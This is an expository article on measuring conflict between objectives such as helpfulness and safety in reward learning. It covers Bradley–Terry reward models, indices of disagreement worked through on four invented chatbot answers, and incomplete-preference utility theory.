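# Measuring Conflict Among Several Objectives, Incomparable Judgements and the Single Reward

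## What does it mean for objectives to disagree and for options to be incomparable?

People usually judge an option by more than one standard. A patient weighs a drug's effect against its side effects, an architect weighs cost against fire safety, and a company that trains a chatbot wants answers that are both helpful and safe. Decision theorists and machine learning researchers turn each standard into an objective, a function that gives every option a single score. Two objectives disagree about a pair of options when the first option scores higher on one objective and the second scores higher on the other. Often a person can still say which option is better overall. When they can't, and they don't think the two are equally good either, the options are incomparable.

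Economists and philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. The question now also matters in practice, because developers train language models on human judgements about pairs of answers and reduce those judgements to a single number, the reward.

### How a reward comes out of comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having a human overseer compare two short stretches of the program's behaviour (trajectory segments) and state which is preferable, instead of assuming that the environment supplies a reward.

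Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the procedure for language models into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher ratings. This procedure is now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences, but *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes using a reward model as the standard approach.

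The second step needs a rule that connects choices to numbers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Zermelo's name for the hidden quantity was "playing strength". In reward learning it is the reward r, and the chance that a person prefers option X to option Y is

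P(X ≻ Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If X and Y have the same reward, the probability that X is preferred is 50%. If X's reward is higher by 2, the probability is about 88%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it.

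Developers fit the model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method, including that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z) and that they depend on one scalar reward rather than several dimensions. The guide adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

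### Four answers and two objectives

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to bring down a child's fever, and someone gives each of four possible answers a score out of ten on each of two objectives. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exact doses of several drugs, no warnings | 9 | 2 |
| B | Dose of one drug, its limits, signs that call for a doctor | 7 | 6 |
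| C | Ways to keep the child comfortable, advice to phone a doctor | 4 | 7 |
| D | A few vague sentences, one of them out of date | 3 | 5 |

For any comparison pair, the utility difference vector δ lists the first answer's score minus the second's on each objective. It has one entry for each of the d objectives, so here it has two.

| Pair | δ (helpfulness, safety) | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −4) | conflict |
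| A and C | (5, −5) | conflict |
| A and D | (6, −3) | conflict |
| B and C | (3, −1) | conflict |
| B and D | (4, 1) | B dominates D |
| C and D | (1, 2) | C dominates D |

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B and C both dominate D. A pair conflicts when δ has both positive and negative entries, meaning that each option is better on at least one objective. Four of the six pairs conflict, some much more sharply than others. Researchers have devised numerical indices of disagreement to measure such differences.

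Choosing between two options is easy when one dominates the other, meaning that at least one objective favours it and none favours the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that one can then prefer the dominant option without contradicting any objective. When objectives conflict, no equally simple rule is plausible in every application.

### Better, worse, equally good, or none of these

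A person who compares two options can judge that the first is better, that the second is better, that the two are equally good (indifference), or that none of these holds (incomparability, written ∥). Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) take these four judgements from the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*.

Two options can be comparable even when the objectives conflict. If B is two points less helpful than A but four points safer, the scores on the two objectives favor different options, yet many people would pick B without hesitation. A and B are incomparable only if neither can be judged better overall. The theory of incomplete preferences describes how conflict can lead to incomparability.

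Incomparability differs from indifference, although in both cases the person has no preference to report. A person is indifferent between A and a copy of A with one comma moved, because δ is (0, 0) and whoever picks the copy gives up nothing. A and C both have a total score of 11, but δ between them is (5, −5), so whoever picks C gives up five points of helpfulness to gain five points of safety.

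The equal totals also depend on weighting the two objectives equally, and nothing in the scores supports that. If safety counts double, C leads A by 18 to 13, but if helpfulness counts double, A leads by 20 to 15.

Treating every conflict as a tie, which the encyclopedia's entry on preferences lists among the common ways of handling conflict, leads to a contradiction if a tie means that two options are equally good. A would tie with both C and D, so C and D would have to be equally good, but C beats D on both objectives. The entry's own objection is that, under this rule, a small disadvantage on one objective can offset a large advantage on another. B and C are a mild example, since B's three-point lead in helpfulness would count for no more than C's one-point lead in safety.

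### What incomparability is easily confused with

The concept closest to incomparability is incommensurability, a term philosophers have used for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, draw the distinction most useful for reward learning: values are incommensurable when one cannot reduce them to a common measure, and options are incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. The revised version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry instead applies "incommensurable" to the options themselves and reserves "incomparable" for the narrower case in which no positive relation of value holds between them.

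Helpfulness and safety may well lack a common unit. Both are scored out of ten, but that is a convention of the scoring sheet and does not make a point of one worth a point of the other. B is still better than D because it leads on both objectives, so no exchange rate is needed to compare them. Options can therefore be comparable even when the values are incommensurable. Options can be incomparable only if there is no common unit, because an agreed exchange rate would convert every answer's scores into a total, and any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

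People also decline to judge because they don't know enough. A labeller with no idea of the right dose might skip B against D, although B dominates D, and a few minutes with a medical reference would let them judge. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes this as incompleteness that one can resolve in exactly one way, because the person has a complete preference that observation or reflection would reveal. It contrasts this with gaps that nobody can resolve, typically because the person cannot weigh the options' advantages against each other. Its example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, where more facts about pyramids or pandas may not help.

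Drago and colleagues make a similar distinction and limit their theory to incomparability that comes from conflict. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice because a labeller who clicks "can't decide" leaves the same record in either case. Drago and colleagues note that practical systems do not try to distinguish them.

People can also disagree with each other without any of them finding the options incomparable. Suppose half of a company's labellers always choose A over C, the other half always choose C over A, and none of them finds the choice difficult. Their pooled record shows an even split. Labellers who thought A and C equally good and clicked at random would produce the same split, and so might labellers who found the two incomparable but had to click something. If the interface offers only "first" and "second", the Bradley–Terry model gives A and C equal rewards in all three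 cases.

### Objectives as voters

Disagreement between people differs from conflict between one person's values, but the same mathematics can describe both. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward with a vector of rewards. Each entry can measure either one value, such as environmental impact, or one stakeholder's satisfaction.

This lets researchers borrow from the theory of voting, with objectives in place of voters and dominance in place of unanimity. For example, B beats D by two votes to none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Kenneth May used this idea in 1954 to explain why people's choices between pairs sometimes run in a circle. Suppose three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three objectives. The first beats the second on two of the three objectives, the second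 beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Someone who always goes with the majority of objectives will therefore have circular preferences, which no single reward can reproduce.

Objectives are only partly like voters. Majority rule appeals to us among people because we think each person's wishes should count equally, but we have no such reason to count objectives equally. Suppose answer A beats answer B on helpfulness and loses on one other objective, so the vote is tied. If a developer then splits helpfulness into accuracy, clarity and completeness, and A beats B on all three, A wins by three votes to one, even though the answers haven't changed. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, majority rule requires the aspects to have equal value, so people commonly use it to combine the wishes of different persons but not general aspects of a decision.

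A subtler difference concerns Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in voting theory, which shows that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. This makes sense for an electorate, because voters may change their minds before the next election. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it makes no sense for moral values, because a value can rank given options in only one way. For example, A will always be more helpful than C. If Hurley is right, the theorem does not by itself rule out a sensible way of combining objectives, though her argument doesn't provide one.

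### The completeness axiom

Most formal theories of choice exclude the fourth judgement, incomparability, by adopting the completeness axiom: for any two options X and Y, either X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent. Economists commonly take the axiom for granted. People often don't need it in everyday life, since someone who knows which of five objects they like best doesn't need to rank the other four.

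Standard reward learning assumes the completeness axiom because it gives each answer a single number, r. For any two answers A and C, either one number is larger or the two are equal, so no value of r(A) − r(C) can represent "incomparable". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise reward and utility functions on this ground in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people have "preferential gaps", for instance between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

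The labels follow the same pattern. *RENEW* (2026) sets out the usual scheme, which has one code for each direction of preference and a third, 0.5, for "equally preferred". Around 1970, statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties, but a tie still means indifference rather than incomparability.

Drago and colleagues report that when an expert declines to choose, a common workaround is to attribute the refusal to irrationality and discard the pair. Suppose labellers decline all four conflicting pairs among the fever answers. Only two judgements remain, B over D and C over D. They do not settle the order of B and C, and neither involves A. Fang and colleagues explain that an overall ranking requires comparisons that link all the options, but every comparison between A and another answer has been discarded.

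## How can the disagreement be put into a number?

Four of the six pairs of fever answers conflict, and that count is an index of disagreement. But it counts B and C, which differ by (3, −1), the same as A and C, which differ by (5, −5). Other indices distinguish these two cases by measuring how strongly the objectives diverge on a single pair, but most of them change when someone rescales one of the objectives.

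Indices also differ in what they describe. Some describe one pair of options and others a whole set of pairs. A few, which come from the study of elections, describe a single option.

### Counting the pairs that conflict

The share of conflicting pairs is the number of pairs that conflict divided by the total number of pairs. For the fever answers, it is 4/6, or about 67%.

Statisticians usually report this count in another form, Kendall's rank correlation τ. Take two objectives and n options. A pair of options is concordant if both objectives favour the same option, and discordant if they favour different ones. Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues, in *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, give the formula as

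τ = (N_c − N_d) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where N_c and N_d are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs and the denominator is the number of all pairs. The value is 1 when the objectives put the options in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly opposite. The fever answers have two concordant and four discordant pairs, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3.

If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, and the share of conflicting pairs is (1 − τ)/2. Here that is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, as expected. If a judge states a preference only when one option dominates the other and otherwise says "incomparable", then (1 − τ)/2 is also the share of pairs the judge labels incomparable. A judge who will give up a little helpfulness for a lot of safety uses the label less often, so (1 − τ)/2 is an upper limit on how often people use it if they withhold judgement only because of conflict.

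The share of conflicting pairs equals (1 − τ)/2 only when there are no ties, and scores out of ten tie often. If D's safety score rises from 5 to 6, it ties with B's. B still dominates D and four of the six pairs still conflict, but only one pair is now concordant, so τ drops to −1/2 and (1 − τ)/2 gives 75% instead of 67%. Goodman and Kruskal's variant divides by N_c + N_d only and gives −0.6, which corresponds to 80%, the share of conflicting pairs among the five without a tie. Counting the conflicting pairs directly is safer when scores are coarse.

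Two other correlations are common. Spearman's uses ranks and is −0.4 for the fever answers. Pearson's uses the scores themselves and is −0.67. Pearson's reflects the size of the differences, and multiplying all safety scores by 4 does not change it. But it measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it can understate conflict when they follow a curve. Chugh and colleagues plot 30 options along a curve on which every pair conflicts, and Kendall's τ is −1 while Pearson's correlation is −0.91.

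Their review also describes an index by De Freitas and colleagues, which adds up the gaps between each option's ranks on two objectives and divides the sum by the largest possible total. Among the fever answers, A comes first on helpfulness and last on safety, so its gap is 3. The gaps for B, C and D are 0, 2 and 1, so the total is 6 out of a possible 8, or 75%. Kendall's τ gives 67% for the same answers, although Chugh and colleagues call the two measures equivalent. The measures do agree in the review's examples, where either every pair conflicts or none does.

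These values depend on which options are in the set. Without D, every remaining pair conflicts and τ is −1. Adding ten more vague answers that B and C both dominate would raise τ. This matters because engineers often compute τ only on the Pareto front, the options that no other option dominates. With two objectives and no ties, every pair on the front conflicts by definition, so τ is −1 whatever the objectives are. With three or more objectives, τ between two of them can take other values on the front.

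*A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin, 2025) treats two objectives as strongly conflicting if τ is below −0.5 and strongly harmonious if it is above 0.5. Without ties, τ is below −0.5 when more than 75% of pairs conflict and above 0.5 when fewer than 25% do. Helpfulness and safety conflict on two in three pairs of fever answers, which is not a strong conflict by this standard.

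### What to expect by chance

The share of conflicting pairs also depends heavily on the number of objectives. Suppose d objectives are unrelated, so that each favours X or Y with probability 1/2 regardless of the others. The pair avoids conflict only if all d favour X or all d favour Y, and each of these has probability (1/2)^d. The expected share of conflicting pairs is therefore

1 − 2 · (1/2)^d = 1 − 2^(1−d).

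The expected disagreement among unrelated objectives is 50% for two objectives, 75% for three, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. A figure of 94% would therefore show strong opposition between two objectives, but would be expected for five unrelated ones.

More generally, adding an objective can turn dominance into conflict but can never undo a conflict. Brockhoff and Zitzler (2007) note that more objectives can therefore mean more incomparable options. Engineers call two options "incomparable" whenever neither dominates the other. Chugh and colleagues report that search programs that rely on dominance may stall with four or more objectives, because two candidate designs will probably each beat the other on some objective.

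Real objectives are seldom unrelated. If the scores on two objectives follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

arccos(ρ) / π.

To see why, we can draw two options at random and divide each difference by its standard deviation. We can then write the differences as δ₁ = Z₁ and δ₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. δ₁ changes sign across one line through the origin and δ₂ across another, so the signs differ in two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge has angle arccos(ρ), so together they cover a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle.

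With ρ = 0 the objectives disagree on 50% of pairs, as before. With ρ = 0.5 they disagree on 33%, and with ρ = 0.9 still on 14%. Two objectives can therefore be highly correlated and still disagree on many individual choices. *MILP Method for Objective Reduction in Multi-objective Optimization* (Vázquez, Fernández Torres and colleagues, 2017) raises the related objection that methods that discard objectives because they correlate with others cannot guarantee that the remaining objectives leave all dominance relations unchanged.

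### The spread of the differences

For a single pair, Drago and colleagues measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the entries of δ. If m is the mean of the entries, then

spread(δ) = √( Σ(δᵢ − m)² / d ).

With two objectives this is half the gap between the entries, |δ₁ − δ₂|/2.

| Pair | δ | Mean m | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −4) | −1 | 3 |
| A and C | (5, −5) | 0 | 5 |
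| A and D | (6, −3) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| B and C | (3, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| B and D | (4, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C and D | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Geometrically, the formula treats δ as a point with one coordinate per objective. The points (t, t, …, t), where all objectives differ by the same amount, form a diagonal line. The squared distance from δ to a point on this line is Σ(δᵢ − t)², which is smallest when t equals the mean m, so the nearest point on the line is (m, m, …, m). Subtracting that point from δ leaves the conflict component, whose length is √d times the spread. For A and B, the mean is −1 and the conflict component is (3, −3). Its length is √18 ≈ 4.24, which is √2 times the spread of 3.

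The distance from the diagonal does not show whether a pair conflicts. If one answer is nine points more helpful than another and equally safe, it dominates the other, yet δ = (9, 0) has a spread of 4.5, the same as A and D. Adding the same amount to every entry moves δ parallel to the diagonal and leaves the spread unchanged. Drago and colleagues base the probability of an "incomparable" label on the spread because, they say, dispersion is highest when the options are in conflict. That is true for vectors δ of a given length, but not for vectors of different lengths.

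Recovering the signs requires comparing the spread with the mean. With two objectives, the entries of δ are m plus the spread and m minus the spread, so they have opposite signs exactly when the spread is larger than |m|. The spread is smaller than |m| for B and D (1.5 against 2.5) and larger for A and D (4.5 against 1.5). With d > 2 objectives, a spread below |m|/√(d − 1) guarantees dominance and one above |m|√(d − 1) guarantees conflict, but either is possible in between. For five objectives, this uncertain range runs from half of |m| to twice |m|.

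The spread also depends on units. If a developer scores safety out of 40 instead of 10, every safety score is multiplied by 4, but the answers and the sign of every score difference stay the same. δ for B and D goes from (4, 1) to (4, 4), so its spread falls from 1.5 to 0, while the spread for C and D rises from 0.5 to 3.5. B and C, whose δ is now (3, −4), also have a spread of 3.5, so a pair with dominance and a pair in conflict get the same value.

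The usual remedy is to rescale every objective to run from 0 to 1. This removes the arbitrary unit but makes the result depend on the best and worst options in the set. The safety scores of the fever answers run from 2 to 7, a range of 5. Adding one dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 would widen the range to 7 and shrink the rescaled safety differences between the original answers by more than a quarter.

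The number of objectives affects the spread less than it affects the share of conflicting pairs. If the objectives are unrelated and their differences average zero with equal variance, the expected squared spread is (d − 1)/d times that variance, where d is the number of objectives. It rises from half the variance at d = 2 to four fifths at d = 5 and never exceeds the variance.

Averaging the spread over pairs gives an index for a set, which is 2.75 for the fever answers. Drago and colleagues also suggest an index that needs no scores, the probability that the expert labels a pair from the set "incomparable". In their model, this probability has an upper bound that grows with the average spread. However, the probability depends on both the conflict between the objectives and how readily the expert withholds judgement, so two experts can give different values for the same answers.

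### Weighing advantages against disadvantages

Economists have a measure for one pair that does register dominance. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, wanted to explain why some choices are harder than others even when the better option is better by the same amount. Their value-dissimilarity ratio divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the differences on the separate attributes:

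|U(x) − U(y)| / Σ|βₖ(xₖ − yₖ)|,

where U(x) = Σβₖxₖ and βₖ is the weight of attribute k. If all weights are 1, this is simply |Σδᵢ| / Σ|δᵢ|. In other words, add up the points by which x leads (G) and the points by which it trails (L), and compute |G − L| / (G + L). It has the same form as Goodman and Kruskal's correlation, with points in place of pairs.

The ratio is 1 exactly when one option dominates the other, because then nothing cancels, and 0 when advantages and disadvantages cancel completely. A low ratio therefore means strong conflict. The ratio is 0 for A and C, 1/3 for A and B and for A and D, 1/2 for B and C, and 1 for the two pairs in which one option dominates. Shubatt and Yang treat the ratio as a measure of how easy a comparison is, and people in their experiments made more errors when it was low.

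One of their examples has three attributes with equal weights. An option (10, 7, 9) differs from (3, 15, 5) by (7, −8, 4), so its overall lead is 3. The absolute differences sum to 19, which makes the ratio 3/19, or about 0.16. If (3, 14, 9) replaces the first option, the differences become (0, −1, 4). The lead is still 3, but the ratio rises to 3/5. The second comparison is easier because there are fewer and smaller differences to add up.

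For two objectives in conflict, the ratio is |m| divided by the spread. A–B and A–D have the same ratio, although their spreads are 3 and 4.5, because the difference in average score grows in proportion to the spread. The ratio therefore does not measure how much is at stake. A pair that differs by (0.3, −0.1) has the same ratio as B and C, though a parent would hardly notice a few tenths of a point.

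If the weights are estimated from people's actual choices, the units of each scale don't affect the ratio. Making the safety scale four times as long cuts the estimated weight of safety to a quarter, so the ratio stays the same. But the units do matter if someone has only the scores and sets all weights to 1. With the longer scale, the ratio for A and C then rises from 0 to 0.6 while the ratio for B and C falls from 0.5 to 0.14, so B and C become the hardest pair to compare. Only the pairs in which one option dominates the other keep the same ratio under any positive weights.

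The ratio also tends to fall as objectives are added. With many unrelated objectives, the advantages and disadvantages largely cancel, and the typical ratio for d objectives is about 1/√d, or 0.2 for 25 objectives.

### Counting objectives as votes

If objectives are like voters, indices of disagreement in an electorate can also measure conflict between objectives. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare several of them. One is the agreement index, the average over all pairs of options of

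|2p − 1|,

where p is the share of voters who prefer the first option to the second. A unanimous pair counts as 1 and an evenly split pair as 0. For the fever answers the index is 2/6, or 1/3. With two objectives and no ties it is always 1 minus the share of conflicting pairs, but with more it makes finer distinctions. A split of three objectives to one counts as 1/2, whereas the share of conflicting pairs makes no difference between a narrow split and a lopsided one.

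Even with this refinement, the index can be manipulated in the same way as majority rule, by splitting helpfulness into accuracy, clarity and completeness. If every answer gets its old helpfulness score on all three, |2p − 1| for A and B rises from 0 to 1/2, as if the objectives agreed more. The spread falls from 3 to about 2.6, the ratio falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and the total now favours A instead of B, while only the count of conflicting pairs stays the same.

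Two further indices measure how controversial a single option is. Rank variance is the variance of the option's rank across voters. Divisiveness uses Borda scores, where an option's Borda score from a voter is the number of options the voter ranks below it. For an option x and each other option y, the voters divide into those who prefer x to y and those who prefer y to x. The divisiveness of x is the difference between its average Borda scores in the two groups, averaged over all y.

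| Answer | Rank on helpfulness | Rank on safety | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The divisiveness values need a convention for cases where one of the two groups is empty and so has no average. This happens with B and D, because both objectives prefer B. The table counts such cases as 0. Ouaguenouni and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that, in every subset of the options, each option comes first for at least some voters. They argue that an option which fails this condition is never a source of disagreement. B is a counterexample, because it comes first on neither objective among A, B and C, yet it conflicts with both A and C. Its zeros in the table mean only that both objectives rank it second. That may make B a good compromise, but choosing between A and B still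 means accepting a worse result on one objective.

The two indices also differ in how they treat minorities. Ouaguenouni and colleagues give an example with 15 options in which half the voters rank one option first and half rank it last. That option has a rank variance of 49 and a divisiveness of 14. If only 5% rank it first and the rest rank it last, the rank variance drops to 9.3, but the divisiveness is still 14.

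### Asking whether an objective can go

Engineers who optimise designs have a more practical reason to measure conflict, because every objective they can drop makes the search easier. In *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, Purshouse and Fleming (2003) say that two objectives conflict when a change to a design improves one and worsens the other, and are in harmony when it improves both. They stress that the same two objectives can show both. Chugh and colleagues define the terms more strictly. Two objectives conflict if they disagree about at least one pair of designs, and are in total conflict only if they disagree about every pair. Among the fever answers, helpfulness and safety conflict on some pairs and are in harmony on others, so neither is total.

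Brockhoff and Zitzler apply the idea to whole sets of objectives. In the version that Vázquez and colleagues set out, two sets of objectives conflict if they produce different dominance relations among the options. A set is redundant if a smaller part of it produces the same relation. Suppose one design is better than another on two objectives and worse on a third. Dropping either of the first two does not change the relation, since each design is still better on one objective, but dropping the third makes the first design dominate the second.

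The size of the error is the largest disadvantage that dropping an objective hides. If a developer drops safety, A beats C although A is 5 points less safe. No other pair hides a larger disadvantage, so the error is 5. Dropping helpfulness makes D beat A although D is 6 points less helpful, so that error is 6. These numbers again depend on units. Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 makes both errors 1, the maximum, so neither objective is more dispensable than the other. But if helpfulness is included three times under different names, dropping two of the copies causes no error. *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* presents algorithms that remove objectives while preserving as much of the dominance structure as possible.

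### Patterns that pairwise indices miss

A single number for two objectives can hide opposite relations between them in different regions. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues plot two objectives that conflict over the lower half of one objective's range and are in harmony over the upper half. The objectives appear independent when Kendall's τ is calculated for the whole set.

They also describe a conflict among three objectives that does not appear between any two. None of their 19 options scores above 50 on all three objectives, yet no two objectives correlate strongly. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Consider two sets of four answers, with scores for helpfulness, safety and clarity:

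- Set P: (8, 8, 2), (8, 2, 8), (2, 8, 8), (2, 2, 2)
- Set Q: (8, 8, 8), (8, 2, 2), (2, 8, 2), (2, 2, 8)

In both P and Q, τ is 0 for any two objectives, and three of the six pairs of answers conflict. The average spreads and average value-dissimilarity ratios are also identical. But Q contains an answer that is good at everything, while every answer in P is poor on at least one objective. The indices match because Q is P with every score x replaced by 10 − x. This reverses the sign of every difference, as swapping the two options in each pair would, and none of these indices depends on the order of the options. Telling P from Q requires looking at the scores themselves, which Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues do with a map of which combinations of good and poor scores occur.

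Ouaguenouni and colleagues found that the agreement index can also fail to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In one population, voters hold all six possible rankings of a, b and c equally often. In another, half the voters rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair of options splits the voters evenly in both populations, so the agreement index is 0 in both, yet only the second consists of two opposed camps. Rank variance distinguishes the populations. It is 2/3 for every option in the first, but in the second it is 1 for a and c and 0 for b, which every voter ranks in the middle. Comparing the voters two at a time would also work, since every τ in the second population is either 1 or −1.

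Rank variance and divisiveness succeed because they use information that pairwise votes do not contain, which is how often each option comes first among three. Even that is not always enough, because Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for any size k, two populations can have identical first choices in all subsets of up to k options but different ones in some subset of k + 1. The problem disappears under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. It gives each option a single strength, so pairwise votes determine everything else. A developer who assumes a single reward of this kind therefore rules out the patterns that pairwise votes cannot show.

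The shape of the Pareto front matters too. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) sorts test problems by how sharply the front bends, on the grounds that rank correlations often fail to capture complex conflicts. The fever answers C, B and A form a front, and after rescaling, the line through them turns by 45° at B. But the size of the angle alone doesn't show whether B is a good compromise. The real B gives up little on either objective. If it scored only 5 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, it would be a poor compromise, yet the line would turn by the same angle in the opposite direction.

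### The indices side by side

| Index | Describes | Fever answers | Depends on signs? | Depends on size of differences? | Depends on units? | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conflicting pairs | Set of pairs | 67% | Yes | No | No | Any; never falls when one is added |
| Kendall's τ | Set of pairs | −1/3 | Yes | No | No | Two at a time |
| Spread | One pair | 0.5 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Any; rises slightly if unrelated |
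| Value-dissimilarity ratio | One pair | 0 to 1 | Yes; 1 only under dominance | Only relative to each other | Yes, unless choices set the weights | Any; tends to fall if unrelated |
| Agreement index | Set of pairs | 1/3 | Yes | No | No | Any; changes if one enters twice |
| Rank variance | One option | 0 to 2.25 | Only through ranks | No | No | Any |
| Divisiveness | One option | 0 to 3 | Only through ranks | No | No | Any |
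| Error from dropping an objective | Set of objectives | 5 (safety), 6 (helpfulness) | Yes | Yes, largest hidden loss | Yes | Any; copies add no error |

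## When does disagreement make two options incomparable?

Measures of conflict describe the options, but incomparability also depends on who is judging them. Someone with an exact exchange rate between helpfulness and safety can compare all the fever answers, while someone with no idea of the rate can say only that B and C are both better than D. Most people have a rough idea of the rate, and decision theorists describe them with a set of utility functions instead of one.

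### Many utilities instead of one

The standard theory of choice under risk deals with lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of a single utility function. One of these conditions, completeness, requires that the person can compare any two lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that this might not hold and suggested that a vector of utilities could then replace the single number, but they didn't work out the idea.

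In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness, which he thought "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He looked for a single utility function that gives lottery p a higher expected utility than lottery q whenever a person prefers p, and gives them equal expected utilities whenever the person is indifferent. The reverse can fail, because the function also assigns numbers to lotteries that the person cannot compare. We therefore cannot reconstruct the preference from the function.

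In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) solved this problem with a set of utility functions. They assume that preferences are reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself) and transitive. They also assume independence, which means that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and any third lottery D is at least as good as a gamble between A and D at the same odds. Finally, they assume continuity, which means that if every lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

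The theorem also needs the set of possible prizes to be compact, which any finite set of answers is. A reflexive and transitive preference then satisfies independence and continuity if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. So p is better than q when no utility in the set ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. If one utility favours p and another favours q, the two are incomparable. Complete preferences are the special case in which a single utility is enough.

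Dubra and colleagues show that two sets of utilities represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after all constant functions are added to each. Roughly, the preference stays the same if one rescales the utilities, shifts them or adds weighted averages of them to the set. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* extends the approach to more general spaces. There, a standard continuity condition guarantees that a representing set exists if the space has countably many dimensions, but not always if it has more.

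Efe Ok had published a version for choices without risk in 2002. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) apply it to a finite set of trajectories in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. In this setting, a set of utilities can represent any preferences that are reflexive and transitive. Two trajectories are incomparable exactly when some utility favours the first and another favours the second. Finding the smallest number of utilities needed is computationally hard.

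### Why conflict alone is not enough

The utilities in these theorems can differ from the objectives. Suppose each objective is a utility function, and the person accepts that one lottery is at least as good as another whenever every objective ranks it at least as high. Then every utility in the set is a weighted sum of the objectives, with non-negative weights, plus a constant, so the set of utilities can be described by a set of weights. The reasoning goes back to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about adding up the welfare of individuals.

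Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety. If one answer leads by g points of helpfulness and trails by l points of safety, its weighted total is higher when wg > (1 − w)l, or

w > l / (g + l).

For A and B, g is 2 and l is 4, so A is better only if helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight.

| Pair | First answer is better if w is above | w anywhere in [0.3, 0.6] | w anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] |
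|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 | B better | B better |
| A and C | 1/2 | incomparable | incomparable |
| A and D | 1/3 | incomparable | A better |
| B and C | 1/4 | B better | B better |

With a known weight, every conflicting pair is ranked or exactly tied. At w = 0.55, for example, the order is B, A, C, D. If the judge knows only a range for the weight, a pair is incomparable when its threshold lies strictly inside that range. All four pairs conflict, but only two are incomparable when the range is [0.3, 0.6], and only one when it is [0.4, 0.6].

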